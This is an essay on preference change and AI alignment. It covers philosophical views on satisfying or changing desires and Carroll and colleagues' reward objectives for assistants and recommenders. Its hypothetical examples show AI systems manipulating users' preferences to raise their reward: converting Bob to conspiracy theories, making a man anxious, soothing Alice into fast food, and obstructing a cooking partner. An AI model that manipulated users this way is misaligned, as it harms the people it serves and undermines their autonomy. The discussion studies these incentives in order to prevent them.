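In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a simpler case, which Zinke quotes in part. Someone offers to make your life go better by injecting you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and you will always have plenty of the drug. The injections will be neither pleasant nor painful, and your life will otherwise go on as before.

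If a satisfied preference is good in itself, the drug improves your life every morning, and the stronger the craving, the greater the improvement. But few people would accept the offer. Parfit's solution is to count only global preferences, which are about your life as a whole or a whole part of it. Most people would rather not live as addicts, even with a reliable supply, so the drug makes their lives worse. This works as long as the global preference survives. If the first injection also made you glad to be an addict, the drug would again seem to benefit you. Ann's case has the same problem, because her parents could begin by removing her objection.

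Another solution is antifrustrationism, which Fehige (1998) defends in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*. On this view, a satisfied preference and no preference are equally good, other things being equal. Frustration is bad, and the point of satisfying a preference is to avoid it. The drug therefore does you no good, because it creates a desire and then satisfies it. The same goes for Zinke's fish and dinosaurs. Hemmerich (2023), in *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, treats trivially satisfied desires as a general problem for desire theories of well-being and argues that these theories need a principle for adding desires up.

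Antifrustrationism gets rid of the reason to create preferences, but it also makes removing a preference as good as satisfying it. Suppose a frustrated preference is worth −1 and having no preference is worth 0. The woman who wants an apple and has a banana starts at −1, and there are three ways to help her.

| | Fetch an apple | Get her to want the banana | Remove her wish for an apple |
|---|---|---|---|
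| **A satisfied preference is worth 1** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **A satisfied preference is worth 0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a satisfied preference is worth something, removing her wish is better than doing nothing but not as good as fetching the apple. If it is worth nothing, the three are equally good, and an antifrustrationist has no reason to fetch the apple rather than remove her wish. On this view, satisfaction also can't make up for frustration, so a person with a thousand satisfied preferences and one frustrated one is worse off than someone who wants nothing.

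The phrase "other things being equal" gives some protection, because removing the woman's taste for apples might frustrate her wish to go on enjoying fruit, which would count against the cure. But if satisfying that wish is no better than her not having it, an antifrustrationist could remove it first.

Many people would say that the drug is not a gift and that fetching the apple is better than removing the wish for it. Neither way of valuing a satisfied preference supports both judgments. Valuing it at 1 makes the drug a gift, while valuing it at 0 makes removing the woman's wish as good as fetching the apple.

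### Putting existing preferences first

Zinke suggests a rule that would deal with all these cases. Her Preference Principle is to satisfy people's actual preferences first, and to change them only if satisfying them is impossible, for instance because they are highly unrealistic or in conflict. It applies to preferences that are intrinsic, meaning that people want something for its own sake, and ideal, meaning roughly that they would still want it after thinking calmly with all the relevant information.

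By this rule, Ann's parents may interest her in painting, the friend may persuade her to prefer the sea, Ben gets his food, and nobody has to enter the machine. The rule leaves some details open, such as how much the parents must spend on singing lessons before success counts as impossible. But Zinke worries that a preference utilitarian has no grounds for adopting the rule. If satisfaction is the only good, it is unclear why a preference should take priority merely because somebody already has it.

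The natural explanations refer to a person's autonomy, her identity, or her being the author of her own preferences. Zinke sees no natural place for these in a theory that treats preference satisfaction as the only good. She fears that most variants of the principle have the same problem, including those that distinguish deliberate from unconscious changes. A utilitarian could point out that people usually want such authorship. That would bring autonomy into the theory, but only as one more preference, which somebody could satisfy or change. Zinke concludes that preference utilitarianism is at best an incomplete theory of which actions are good.

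### Changing one's own desires

The advice to change one's desires is much older than utilitarianism. The Stoic philosopher Epictetus tells readers of his *Handbook* to wish for events to happen as they do, rather than ask for events to match their wishes. Descartes's third maxim in the *Discourse on Method* (1637) is to try always to master himself rather than fortune, and to change his desires rather than the order of the world.

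Both men appeal to what a person can control. Epictetus lists desire and aversion among the things that are up to us, and the body, property and reputation among the things that are not. Descartes says that only our thoughts are wholly in our power. He says we should first do our best with external things, then regard whatever we have failed to get as impossible for us and stop regretting it, just as we don't regret not possessing the kingdoms of China or Mexico. This is very close to Zinke's Preference Principle. Epictetus goes further and tells beginners to give up desire altogether for the time being, which is closer to removing preferences than to satisfying them.

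Neither Epictetus nor Descartes argues that the two ways of satisfying a preference are equally good. For a Stoic, virtue is the only real good, so a person who stops craving wealth loses nothing worth having. Epictetus thinks working on one's desires is better than chasing external things. Descartes wants to be content, and thinks longing for what he can't have will make him unhappy.

The Stoics advise people to change their desires because desires are under a person's own control. This reason also fails when somebody else changes the desires. In the *Discourses*, Epictetus says that a tyrant can chain his leg, but that not even Zeus can overpower his will. If a drug or a machine can change what a person wants, her desires are no longer safely under her control, and the advice loses its main justification.

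On the match view, it makes no difference who changes the preferences. Zinke remarks that, by the same reasoning, Ann should adapt her own. There are practical differences. If Ann gives up her ambition herself, she can consider what singing means to her and what else she might do, whereas her parents might be wrong about her voice or just tired of paying for lessons. A preference utilitarian can take this into account as a risk of error or selfishness. But if her parents were perfectly informed and unselfish, there would be no such risk, and he would have no reason to prefer that Ann decide for herself. Anyone who still objects must think that it matters who decides, apart from how many preferences end up satisfied.

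In the cases that make changing preferences look good, changing the world has already failed or was never possible. Ann can't sing, the couple can't afford two trips, and Descartes has done what he could. These cases are good evidence that changing a preference can be better than leaving it unsatisfied. Testing whether it is as good as changing the world requires a case where both are possible and equally easy. For example, walking to the shop for an apple might take ten minutes, and persuading the woman to want her banana might take just as long. Zinke thinks that people typically put more value on changing the facts. A liberal preference utilitarian can insist that the two are equally good and accept the machine as well, but he will have to argue for this from his theory of welfare, because the cases above don't support it.

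## The view that the preferences must be held fixed

Someone who objects to changing the woman's taste in fruit may say that her original wish for an apple determines what counts as helping her. On this view, an assistant that leaves her with a banana has failed, even if she ends up fond of bananas. It should hold her preference fixed and change the world to match, as Anscombe's shopper takes his list as given and fills his basket from it.

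Some philosophers hold a theory of value that seems to support keeping preferences fixed. Computer scientists have studied a goal that puts this view into practice: always judge outcomes by the preferences a person started with. The theory protects a person's preferences only if someone also specifies which preferences count, and the goal protects them less well than one might expect.

### Valuing the forest

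In the rainforest case, Rabinowicz holds that the value lies in the forest's survival rather than in people getting what they want. On this object view, people's wish explains why the survival is valuable but is not part of what is valuable.

One of Rabinowicz's arguments is about motives. Suppose a man wants to understand relativity theory out of pure curiosity, he has thought it over, and nobody else is affected. Rabinowicz thinks the goal that moves the man should have value in a moral theory. It does on the object view, where his understanding is valuable. On the match view, only the satisfaction of his wish is valuable, and he may not care about that at all, because his wish to understand relativity is not conditional on his having that wish.

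Another argument adapts Joseph Butler's criticism of hedonism. If people's only preference were that their preferences be satisfied, there would be nothing to satisfy. The match view therefore works only if people keep caring about things like forests and physics, even though, on that view, neither has any value of its own.

Van Weelden argues for the object view as a theory of welfare. Many people are drawn to preference theories because they think caring about something can make it good for the person who cares. Suppose Evangeline wants to meet the actor William Shatner. On the object view, her desire makes the meeting good for her. On the match view, only the combination of wanting to meet him and meeting him is good for her, and it would be good for her even if she were indifferent to that combination. So the match view looks like a theory on which one thing, satisfied desire, is good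 for people whatever their attitude to it.

Van Weelden gets the same result from the idea that nothing can be good for a person if she is indifferent to it. Evangeline could long to meet Shatner but be indifferent to the more complicated fact that she both longs to meet him and meets him. Van Weelden notes that the philosopher Dale Dorsey also prefers the object view for this reason.

These arguments should worry anyone who likes preference theories for letting people determine what is good for them. They are weaker against someone who simply thinks satisfied desire is the only good thing, because he can accept that his theory is objective and still hold it.

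The object view suggests that an AI assistant should find out what the woman wants and make that its goal, rather than aim for a match between her wishes and her fruit.

### What the object view leaves open

Suppose the assistant talks her into wanting the banana as much as she wanted the apple. On the match view, having a satisfied desire is now good for her, while on the object view, having the banana is good for her because she wants it. Van Weelden grants for the sake of argument that the two views may give every person exactly the same level of welfare, and differ only about which things are good for her and why. He allows that they might still differ over prospects that never come about.

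If an AI maximises her welfare, moving from the match view to the object view need not change the score it gives any action. It could still do as well by persuading her to want the banana as by going to the shop. A designer who wants to remove the incentive to persuade her must also ensure that the banana doesn't become good for her merely because she has come to want it.

In Rabinowicz's version, we should judge imaginary cases by the preferences people actually have, including their preferences about those cases. If people want the rainforest to survive even if nobody cared about it, its survival would be valuable in that case too. He compares this to the metre. A convention fixes how long a metre is, but an umbrella one metre long would not be shorter if people had adopted a longer standard. They would only describe its length differently. Likewise, persuading everybody to stop caring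 about the forest would not make it worthless.

Rabinowicz finds it hard to say why actual preferences should have such authority. He points out that people worry about suffering in the actual world but not in merely possible ones, and says that the importance of this boundary may be a brute fact.

Even if he is right, his answer concerns the choice between actual and imaginary preferences, while an AI usually has to choose between earlier and later ones. After the assistant has persuaded the woman, her liking for bananas is as real as her wish for an apple was. The object view doesn't determine which of these preferences counts, so somebody has to specify that it is the one she has this morning rather than the one she will have tonight. Preferences fixed in this way, by person and time, can be called reference preferences.

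### Judging a life by someone who will not live it

Fixing the reference preferences has a drawback, which Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, illustrates with choices that change the chooser's preferences. A philosopher can take a teaching post in Oxford or move to Sweden and play the folk fiddle for a living, and he will prefer whichever life he chooses. Another person is deciding whether to marry. If she marries, she will adopt such high standards for marriage that she would rather be single, but if she stays single, she will wish she were married.

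Judging these lives by the person's actual preferences gives no stable answer if "actual" means whatever they prefer in the life they end up with. Whichever life the philosopher chooses, the Oxford life or the fiddler's, is then the best one for him. He would have to know what he was going to do before he could work out what he should do. Rabinowicz avoids this by taking "actual" to mean the same set of preferences whichever life is being judged. Bykvist objects that a person's welfare then depends on a self who may have little in common with the one living the life.

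In one example, his numbers represent a man's attitudes to two possible lives, with positive numbers for a life the man favours and negative numbers for one he dislikes.

| | His attitude to life A | His attitude to life B |
|---|---|---|
| **If he lives life A** | −20 | −20 |
| **If he lives life B** | 20 | 20 |

Suppose he is actually living life A. His actual preferences rate the two lives equally, so by that standard life B would be no better for him. But he hates life A and would love life B if he were living it. Bykvist solves this by letting each possible self judge only the life it lives. Life A then gets −20 and life B gets 20, so life B is better.

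This is a strong objection to fixed preferences as a theory of welfare, but applied without limits it would favour a good deal of manipulation. Bob is the man whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist. If the natural Bob and the converted Bob had led separate whole lives, Bykvist's rule would compare the natural Bob's 10 for being left alone with the converted Bob's 100 for conspiracy theories, and would favour the converted Bob's life. It would rate the results of Zinke's preference adjustment machine, which makes people want whatever is already true, even higher. Bykvist can resist these conclusions because he assumes that the attitudes he compares meet whatever conditions a good theory requires, such as being autonomous and authentic. Those conditions therefore have to rule out the machine, and his rule for comparing lives doesn't supply them.

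Bykvist also assumes that a person keeps the same attitudes throughout each possible life, and he says that his solution doesn't cover conflicts over time or the creation of new preferences. Bob's attitudes change partway through a single life, so Bykvist's argument is good evidence against judging a whole life by the attitudes of someone who never lives it, but much weaker evidence about whether Bob may override his later self.

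Bykvist also makes a point that helps the fixed view. Some preferences apply only if the person still has them later. For example, a person may want to be married next year only if he will still want it then. But someone who wants to be honest and healthy in later life usually wants this even for a future in which he has become dishonest and lazy. Judging that future by his later preferences would ignore what he now wants for it.

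The woman's preference about tomorrow's fruit is probably of the first kind. She wants an apple tomorrow if she will still want one, and otherwise she wants whatever she will then prefer. An assistant that holds this conditional preference fixed could still satisfy it by making her prefer bananas and giving her one. Holding the preference fixed therefore doesn't solve the original problem unless she also has a preference about how her tastes change. The formal model of Carroll and colleagues can't directly express such a higher-order preference, because people in the model evaluate only what happens in the world, not changes from one state of mind to another. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that removing it could help capture personal autonomy.

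### Scoring every step by the first preferences

Carroll and colleagues call the formal version of the fixed view initial reward. Write *V*(θ, *t*) for the value that a person in state of mind θ puts on what happens at step *t*, so that *V*(θ, *t*) is short for *R*(θ, *s*(*t*), *a*(*t*), *s*(*t* + 1)). With θ(0) for the person's state of mind at the start and *H* for the horizon, the AI maximises the expected value of

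*V*(θ(0), 0) + *V*(θ(0), 1) + … + *V*(θ(0), *H* − 1)

The person's preferences may change later, but the score always uses the ones they had at the start. This is one way to read Russell's proposal that machines should act on people's current preferences.

A designer might get this objective without intending to. Designers often train a model of what people value, then train an AI to score well by that model. If the model records a user's values at one moment and the AI optimises for that score over long conversations, the objective resembles initial reward. Carroll and colleagues see a similar idea in 2021 work by Everitt and colleagues, who try to make a system unaware that it can influence its reward.

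Real-time reward, which uses the person's preferences at each step, gave the AI a reason to change Bob so that he would rate it more highly. Initial reward removes that reason because it judges every step by the preferences Bob had at the start. He didn't want conspiracy theories then, so the AI doesn't try to change him. The same applies to the woman whose assistant could teach her to want bananas because the shop closes on Sundays. Her initial preferences give bananas no value, so teaching her to want them never increases the assistant's reward.

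### Holding people to what they first wanted

The result depends on what Bob wants when the AI learns his preferences. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, the AI will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he somehow recovers and wants it to stop, it will try to convert him back, because it still evaluates outcomes by his earlier preferences.

This is lock-in, holding a person to earlier preferences after they have changed their mind or would have. Carroll and colleagues also imagine Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and at first approves of some unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that maximises his initial reward would encourage those patterns, even if he would later have questioned them.

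Their example from a cooking game shows how an AI might prevent a change in preferences. A robot and a human make soup, and the human can put onions in pots or deliver dishes. Each dish is worth 25 points and requires three onions. The human also gets a bonus of θ for each onion and 1 − θ for each delivery, where θ is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much she likes working with onions. Doing a job makes her like it more. Handling an onion moves θ halfway towards 1, and making a delivery halves it.

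Suppose she starts at θ = 0, caring only about deliveries and the score. While crossing the kitchen, she notices that she could easily help the team by dropping an onion into a pot. Doing so would raise θ to one half, and she might then choose to spend more time on onions, which by her original tastes are worth only the points they earn. A robot that maximises initial reward would therefore have a reason to stand in her way, even when the onion would have raised the score. It would do this without being asked, because new experiences might lead her to work less towards what she first wanted.

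One remedy is to measure people's preferences again from time to time, which helps if the preferences have had a chance to change. But if the AI has kept Bob supplied with conspiracy theories, he will say he wants more of them, and the new measurement will match the old one.

### The poet and the glass of water

Initial reward can still give an AI a reason to change people's preferences. Under a fixed objective, a person's later preferences don't affect how the AI scores an outcome, but they do affect what the person does. An assistant scored on whether the woman has an apple might make her crave apples so badly that she goes to the shop herself.

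Carroll and colleagues imagine a man who drinks one unit of water a day but thinks he should drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. His AI can do nothing, or it can raise his aim to three or four by making him anxious about dehydration. If it raises his aim to three, he will drink two, which is what he originally wanted.

| | What he drinks | Value by his first preferences | Value by his preferences then |
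|---|---|---|---|
| **AI does nothing** | 1 unit | −1 | −1 |
| **AI raises his aim to three** | 2 units | 0 | −5 |

Making him anxious is the better policy by his first preferences. He now drinks enough by his old standard, but he falls short of his new one and worries about it. Carroll and colleagues describe the example as somewhat implausible, but it shows how an AI could change what a person wants in order to satisfy his earlier wants.

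Preferences can also change as a side effect. In another of their examples, adapted from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if poetry won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will dislike the life and value each further step of it at −10. The AI's initial reward comes from the ambitious Derek, who wants to be a poet, so the best policy is to turn him into one and keep encouraging him for as long as the AI runs, although this also makes him wish it would stop.

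The AI would make the same choice if the −10 were −10,000, because it only adds up the ambitious Derek's evaluations. This is what Carroll and colleagues mean when they say that initial reward can be arbitrarily bad by the standard of real-time reward.

Someone who takes ambitions seriously might defend the AI for first pushing Derek to become a poet. He wanted to be a poet whether or not it made him happy, so his later unhappiness doesn't show that he was mistaken about what he wanted. It is much harder to defend the AI for continuing to push him after he has lived as a poet and no longer wants to be one. The AI's objective treats the two cases alike because it doesn't account for his change of mind.

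### Comparing with what would have happened anyway

Locking Bob in and turning Derek into a poet may seem like opposite faults, but both make a person's preferences develop differently from how they would have developed without the AI. That difference is influence in Carroll and colleagues' sense. Formally, let *n* be the policy of doing nothing at every step. Let *P*(θ(0), …, θ(*H* − 1) | π) be the probability of each possible course of a person's states of mind when the AI follows policy π. The baseline is

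*P*(θ(0), …, θ(*H* − 1) | *n*)

A policy π influences the person if

*P*(θ(0), …, θ(*H* − 1) | π) ≠ *P*(θ(0), …, θ(*H* − 1) | *n*)

An AI influences a person's preferences when it makes them different from what they would have been if it had left the person alone. An objective has an influence incentive if every policy that is best by that objective does this. If Bob would have stopped being a conspiracy theorist on his own, then an AI that keeps him one is influencing him, even though his preferences stay the same.

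The definition covers good influence as well as bad, including a successful teacher's influence on her pupils. Applying it also requires specifying what counts as doing nothing. This may be easy for an assistant that acts only on request, but a recommender system always has to show its users something. In one example, Carroll and colleagues define doing nothing as showing what a site that ranks by upvotes would show, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary.

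With a baseline in hand, a designer can try to avoid lock-in by letting the reference preferences change as they would have changed anyway. Carroll and colleagues call this natural-shifts reward. The AI maximises the expected value of the sum, over all steps *t* and all states of mind θ, of

*P*(θ(*t*) = θ | *n*) × *V*(θ, *t*)

Each state of mind counts at each step in proportion to how likely it would have been without the AI. They find a similar approach in their earlier work and in a 2022 proposal by Farquhar and colleagues.

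If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, he would have recovered by the second step without the AI, so under natural-shifts reward his natural self evaluates every step after the first. The AI earns 100 for showing him one last batch of conspiracy theories, then 10 a step for leaving him alone. Derek, however, would have stayed ambitious and never become a poet without the AI, so his ambitious self still evaluates every step and the AI still pushes him into poetry. And if people's natural development is poor, as it might be for someone whose unhealthy habits of thought would have lasted, the AI gets no credit for helping them judge better than they otherwise would have.

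A stricter approach is to forbid influence altogether. In constrained real-time reward, the AI maximises the real-time total but may use only policies π for which

*P*(θ(0), …, θ(*H* − 1) | π) = *P*(θ(0), …, θ(*H* − 1) | *n*)

As long as the AI obeys the constraint, it can safely use the person's own evaluation at each step, because it can't change who that person will be.

Very few useful actions pass this test. Carroll and colleagues find that in most of their examples the only policy that passes is to do nothing. This is partly because the examples are small and most of the actions in them change somebody's state of mind. But the problem is likely to be worse in ordinary life. If every experience changes a person's preferences slightly, as Russell thinks, even fetching the woman an apple might fail the test, because it might make her a little fonder of apples. A therapy chatbot or a tutor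 could do almost nothing, since people use them to change.

### Looking only one step ahead

Instead of forbidding influence, a designer can try to make an AI that doesn't benefit from it. If influence pays because it produces better evaluations later, an AI that ignores everything later should have no use for it. Under myopic reward, the AI chooses its action at each step *t* to maximise the expected value of

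*V*(θ(*t*), *t*)

alone. The assistant with the endless supply of bananas would never begin its three weeks of lessons, because they bring no reward on the day it gives them. An AI that meets Bob in his natural state would leave him alone, since 10 is better than −100.

The approach fails when influencing people increases reward immediately, as in Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example. A recommender that looks only one step ahead always chooses a misleading headline over ordinary news, because the loss of trust comes later. One that looks further ahead and is scored on real-time reward shows news until the final step, then uses the headline because the loss of trust can no longer reduce its reward. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

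Some researchers have therefore recommended a shorter horizon and others a longer one. Carroll and colleagues explain this disagreement by noting that the horizon's length has several effects. A longer horizon lets a system learn kinds of influence that take many steps, and gives it time to make up for what it loses by influencing someone. It can also make the score count harm that the influence does later. Which effect matters most depends on the kind of influence. A short horizon also makes a system less capable, and it isn't always easy to tell whether a system ignores the future.

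Fixing the horizon doesn't prevent lock-in either. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI first interacts with him, the AI gets a reward of 100 for showing him more conspiracy theories and −100 for stopping, so it will keep showing them to him, one step at a time.

### Choosing the best version of a person

The objectives so far use preferences that happen to exist at a certain time, or would have existed. A designer could instead choose one state of mind, θ*, as the right one and score everything by it. Carroll and colleagues call this privileged reward:

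*V*(θ*, 0) + *V*(θ*, 1) + … + *V*(θ*, *H* − 1)

One candidate for θ* is the state the person would be in if she had no cognitive biases. Another comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed in 2004 that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, among other improvements. Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with using the right θ* if somebody has found it, but they doubt that anyone can reach such a state, or that a machine can work out from people's biased choices what they would want in it.

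Bykvist gives a further reason for doubt, which is that a person's possible selves might disagree even if each were fully informed. They might agree about preferences that are conditional on the person continuing to hold them. For example, a bachelor who wants to marry only if he will be glad of it may change his mind on learning that he won't be. But selves with different ideals could know all the same facts and still disagree. A theorist could remove the disagreement by defining ideal preferences as those that track what is objectively desirable. But he would then have to know what is desirable before he could say which preferences were ideal, so the preferences could not help him determine what is desirable.

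Derek's case is also a problem if θ* is his ambitious state of mind, because privileged reward is then the same as his initial reward and makes him an unhappy poet. Choosing a good θ* therefore requires checking both that the preferences seem admirable and what an AI would do to the person to satisfy them.

### Giving every version of the person a veto

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal avoids choosing among a person's states of mind. They call a state of mind reachable if some policy of the AI could lead to it, and let each reachable state evaluate the whole course of events. Write *E*(θ, π) for the expected total of *V*(θ, *t*) over all steps when the AI follows π. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

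*E*(θ, π) ≥ *E*(θ, *n*) for every reachable θ

so that no version of the person thinks the policy worse than doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the AI must choose one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is at least as good for every version and better for one. The name of the objective, ParetoUD, combines the two conditions.

ParetoUD permits influence if every version of the person finds the result at least as good as having no AI. It does not require comparing how strong different versions' preferences are, since each version compares policies only by its own standard. Real-time reward favoured influencing the man who gave more generous scores after being influenced, but ParetoUD favours leaving him alone because both versions of him prefer that.

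When the versions disagree, as they do in Bob's case, the AI is usually stuck. Over ten steps, the natural Bob values being left alone at 100, and each batch of conspiracy theories subtracts 110 from that total, so he vetoes every policy that includes one. The converted Bob would be much happier with conspiracy theories, but his preference can't override the veto.

Giving a veto to every version of a person that an AI could create also means that an AI with more power over people has to satisfy more versions of them. If it could turn a woman into a fanatic who hates fruit, it would need the fanatic's approval before fetching the woman an apple, even if it had no intention of making that change. Restricting the vetoes to reasonable versions of the woman would solve this, but someone would have to decide which versions are reasonable.

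### The same numbers in two stories

Carroll and colleagues give a mathematically identical example in which influence looks much more welcome. Diana is tired and sitting on the couch, scrolling through her phone, when her AI trainer nudges her to exercise. If the nudges stop, she becomes tired again.

With the values that the two cases share, the objectives produce the following policies over ten steps. "Act" means showing Bob conspiracy theories or nudging Diana.

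| | Starting as natural Bob or tired Diana | Starting as converted Bob or energised Diana |
|---|---|---|
| **Initial reward** | Never act | Always act |
| **Natural-shifts reward** | Never act | Act once, then stop |
| **Constrained real-time reward** | Never act | Never act |
| **Myopic reward** | Never act | Always act |
| **ParetoUD** | Never act | Never act |

In the first column, all five objectives protect Bob and leave Diana on the couch. In the second, some let Bob stop being a conspiracy theorist and others keep Diana exercising, but none does both.

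Carroll and colleagues conclude from this pair that any objective that depends only on the values and on how states of mind change must treat Bob and Diana alike, since both factors are identical in the two cases. If it is right to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, no such objective can give the right result for both. A designer could use a different objective for each case, but a general-purpose assistant or a social media feed encounters far too many situations for anyone to choose objectives by hand.

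One reply is that the model leaves out whatever makes the two cases different, so a better model would include it. Carroll and colleagues accept that this would help in principle, but expect it to be very hard to gather all the morally relevant information from people and express it as reward. One could also deny that the cases differ. Diana said she didn't want to be bothered, and perhaps the trainer should respect that. Someone who thinks so can accept the first column, but would have to give up a trainer that many people would be glad to have had.

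Designers can therefore either limit an AI to help that every version of a person would welcome, which in many situations means doing nothing, or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk being wrong. Doing nothing is not neutral, since it leaves Charlie with his unhealthy patterns of thought.

Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic about the second course, because people help one another acceptably without any theory of how to treat someone whose preferences change. Friends who disapprove of what happened to Bob and approve of what happened to Diana are more likely to ask how the change came about, and whether Bob could have seen through what he was shown. They rarely judge by adding up how much Bob and Diana each liked what happened.

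## The view that how preferences change is what matters

The difference between Bob's case and Diana's may be how each change comes about. Teachers, therapists and friends with good arguments change what people want all the time, and hardly anyone thinks this is wrong. Someone who causes the same change with lies or a hidden drug does wrong, even if the new preference is sensible.

On this view, the assistant may change the world or the woman's preferences. It may fetch her an apple, or it may tell her truthfully that the bananas are riper this week and let her decide. A designer then has to judge how her preferences change, which takes more than choosing which of them to score the assistant by.

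In a simpler version of Carroll and colleagues' story, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and refuse her unhealthy food, but later tells it to disregard this and order fast food. The assistant should refuse if it goes by her first preferences, but order the food if it goes by her present ones. Someone who cares about how her preferences changed needs to know what happened in between. A doctor may have told her that she can relax the diet, so that her preference changed only because a belief did. She may be tired and hungry after a long day. Or the assistant may have spent months soothing her worries, as in the longer version.

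### The fox and the grapes

The best-known argument for looking at how preferences change comes from the title chapter of Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable, a starving fox can't reach some ripe grapes and declares them sour. Elster points out that the fox thinks them sour only because he is convinced he won't get them. His opinion can therefore hardly justify keeping them from him, though a utilitarian who goes by his wants would see no loss in doing so.

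Elster calls a desire that has adapted to what is available an adaptive preference. In his introduction to the 2016 edition of Elster's book, the philosopher Richard Holton notes that the fable of the fox and the grapes is slightly inaccurate, because the fox makes a mistake about the grapes. If the fox had come to want not to eat them, he would have made no mistake and his desire would be satisfied.

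Holton finds two objections to utilitarianism in the book. The first is that the fox would have been better off with the grapes, however well he adapted to not having them. A supporter of the match view can deny this, but will find the second objection harder to avoid. If preferences adapt without limit, any action will satisfy them, so the aim of satisfying them no longer gives a reason to choose one action over another.

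Elster objects to only some kinds of adaptation. The fox's desires change "behind his back", through a blind psychological drive. *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes this as a non-conscious reaction to the pain of wanting something out of reach. A Stoic or Buddhist who deliberately works to fit his desires to the world is doing what Elster calls character planning, which can be rational.

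An assistant could cause the fox's kind of change without persuading anyone. If it stopped listing restaurants that serve salads, Alice might gradually stop wanting salads.

Still, a rule that allowed only planned changes would be too strict. Elster admits in his preface that he was once too enthusiastic about people choosing their characters. Some states, such as spontaneity, or sleep for an insomniac, can't be achieved by aiming at them. People also come to love a city or a piece of music without planning to.

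### Approving of a preference afterwards

Some philosophers defend adaptive preferences more broadly. Suppose a violinist injures her hand and, over a few years, comes to prefer teaching to performing. She didn't plan this change, and her preference adapted to what was available. Yet if she thinks it over and is glad to have this preference, it seems as good a guide to her life as any other. On this defence, the person's own appraisal distinguishes a reasonable adapted preference from sour grapes. It is hard to say how much reflection the appraisal needs. A moment's thought is too little, since people can approve of inconsistent preferences, but no one can know every relevant fact.

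This test works in two of the three stories about Alice. If she was just tired, she may disapprove of the burger in the morning, and if her doctor relaxed the diet, she will approve of her change of mind. The test fails in the third story, where the assistant soothed her for months, because she will also approve of that change, sincerely and after reflection.

### Being able to steer and stop

In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Nora Ammann argues that AI systems must neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. In her view, whether a change is legitimate depends on how it happens, so two people can acquire the same value, one legitimately and the other illegitimately.

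In Ammann's examples, Daniel is bored by jazz but suspects that he is missing something. He spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts, and comes to love it. Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz and uses coercive persuasion and drugs to make its members love jazz. Ammann sees two differences: how far each person determined the process, and whether each could slow, stop or redirect it. Finley falls in between. A recommender system shows Finley videos about jazz until Finley is obsessed. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley didn't set out to appreciate jazz either, and the system may have encouraged compulsive watching. Ammann offers her criteria as a starting point and leaves this case unsettled.

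Her concern about preventing legitimate change counts against an assistant that refuses Alice fast food forever, even after her doctor's advice, and her concern about causing illegitimate change counts against the soothing. Alice could have told the assistant to stop at any time, but being able to do so is little use if she didn't know what it was doing.

### When the change produces the approval

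Like the converted Bob, the soothed Alice approves because of what the AI did to her. If the only test is whether people approve afterwards, a manipulator can always pass it by changing them thoroughly enough that they approve.

One reply is to require that people approve of a change beforehand. Alice didn't approve of eating badly when she gave her first instruction. But if people must approve of the result in advance, they are again largely locked into their existing preferences, as on the fixed view. Charlie, who endorsed his unhealthy patterns of thought, would never have agreed to lose them, and Daniel couldn't yet fully appreciate what he would later love. Requiring approval only of the method is less demanding, because a patient can agree to therapy without knowing what he will want at the end of it.

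Requiring approval of each step also stops Ann's parents from first removing her objection to interference and then changing her ambition, because she still objects when they take the first step. This requirement gives existing preferences a special role. Zinke could not justify that role by preference satisfaction alone when she proposed her Preference Principle.

A person might also have to know how her preferences are being changed. Some influences work only while she is unaware of them, and a preference she keeps after hearing an honest account of its origin is more plausibly her own. She needs to know while she would still mind, because the soothed Alice may hear what the assistant did and not object.

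Being able to reverse the change is another safeguard, but once Bob is converted, he doesn't want to ask for the conspiracy theories to stop, even though he can. A compulsory pause would help him more, because he recovers once the theories stop. A pause would not help the woman whose assistant has permanently taught her to want bananas, and it would also return Diana to the couch, where she would refuse to exercise.

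So the pause condition doesn't distinguish Bob from Diana, but the other two conditions can, because they depend on facts that aren't in the numbers. Diana may have signed up for a trainer that nudges her, and she may know exactly when it is doing so. If she had told it never to nudge her, then under the process view the trainer should leave her on the couch, which seems right.

An influence that a person agreed to, understood at the time and could undo would be hard to call manipulation. A sceptic can still object that something else shaped the person's agreement, perhaps their upbringing or an advertisement. This is true of all agreement, but a designer only needs to rule out agreement that the AI itself produced, which is a narrower and more practical requirement than ruling out all influence.

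### A good assistant rather than a satisfied user

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose that designers stop using preferences as the target. They argue that people's preferences derive from their values and reasons, and that when something other than better information changes those preferences, it is unclear what matching them would mean. They propose instead that designers align each system with standards suited to its social role, negotiated by the people with a stake in the system.

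The standard for a general-purpose assistant is the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant admits it is unsure what a person wants and leaves hard choices to her. It respects the values behind her requests, and lets those values develop without manipulating or restricting them. It also considers other people, so it may refuse to help her hurt someone.

This removes the fit objective, which scores *m*(*w*, *p*), the match between the world *w* and the woman's preferences *p*. A role-based objective instead scores *q*(*a*, *h*), the quality of an action *a* given the history *h*, which includes what she has said she wants. Her wish for an apple is evidence that fetching one is a good action. But the score doesn't reward agreement between *p* and *w*, so the match created by talking her into wanting a banana adds nothing to it. If the standard for good actions forbids manipulation, talking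 her into it lowers the score.

The problem can come back, with instructions in place of preferences, when a designer adds up these scores over time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a system whose reward depends on the user's current instruction and which maximises the total across instructions. Such a system has an incentive to get the user to give instructions that are easier to carry out. Suppose helping Alice eat well scores 0.6 a day, because it is difficult, and ordering fast food at her request scores 1. Over 30 days the totals are 18 and 30, so the assistant scores higher if it gets her to change the instruction.

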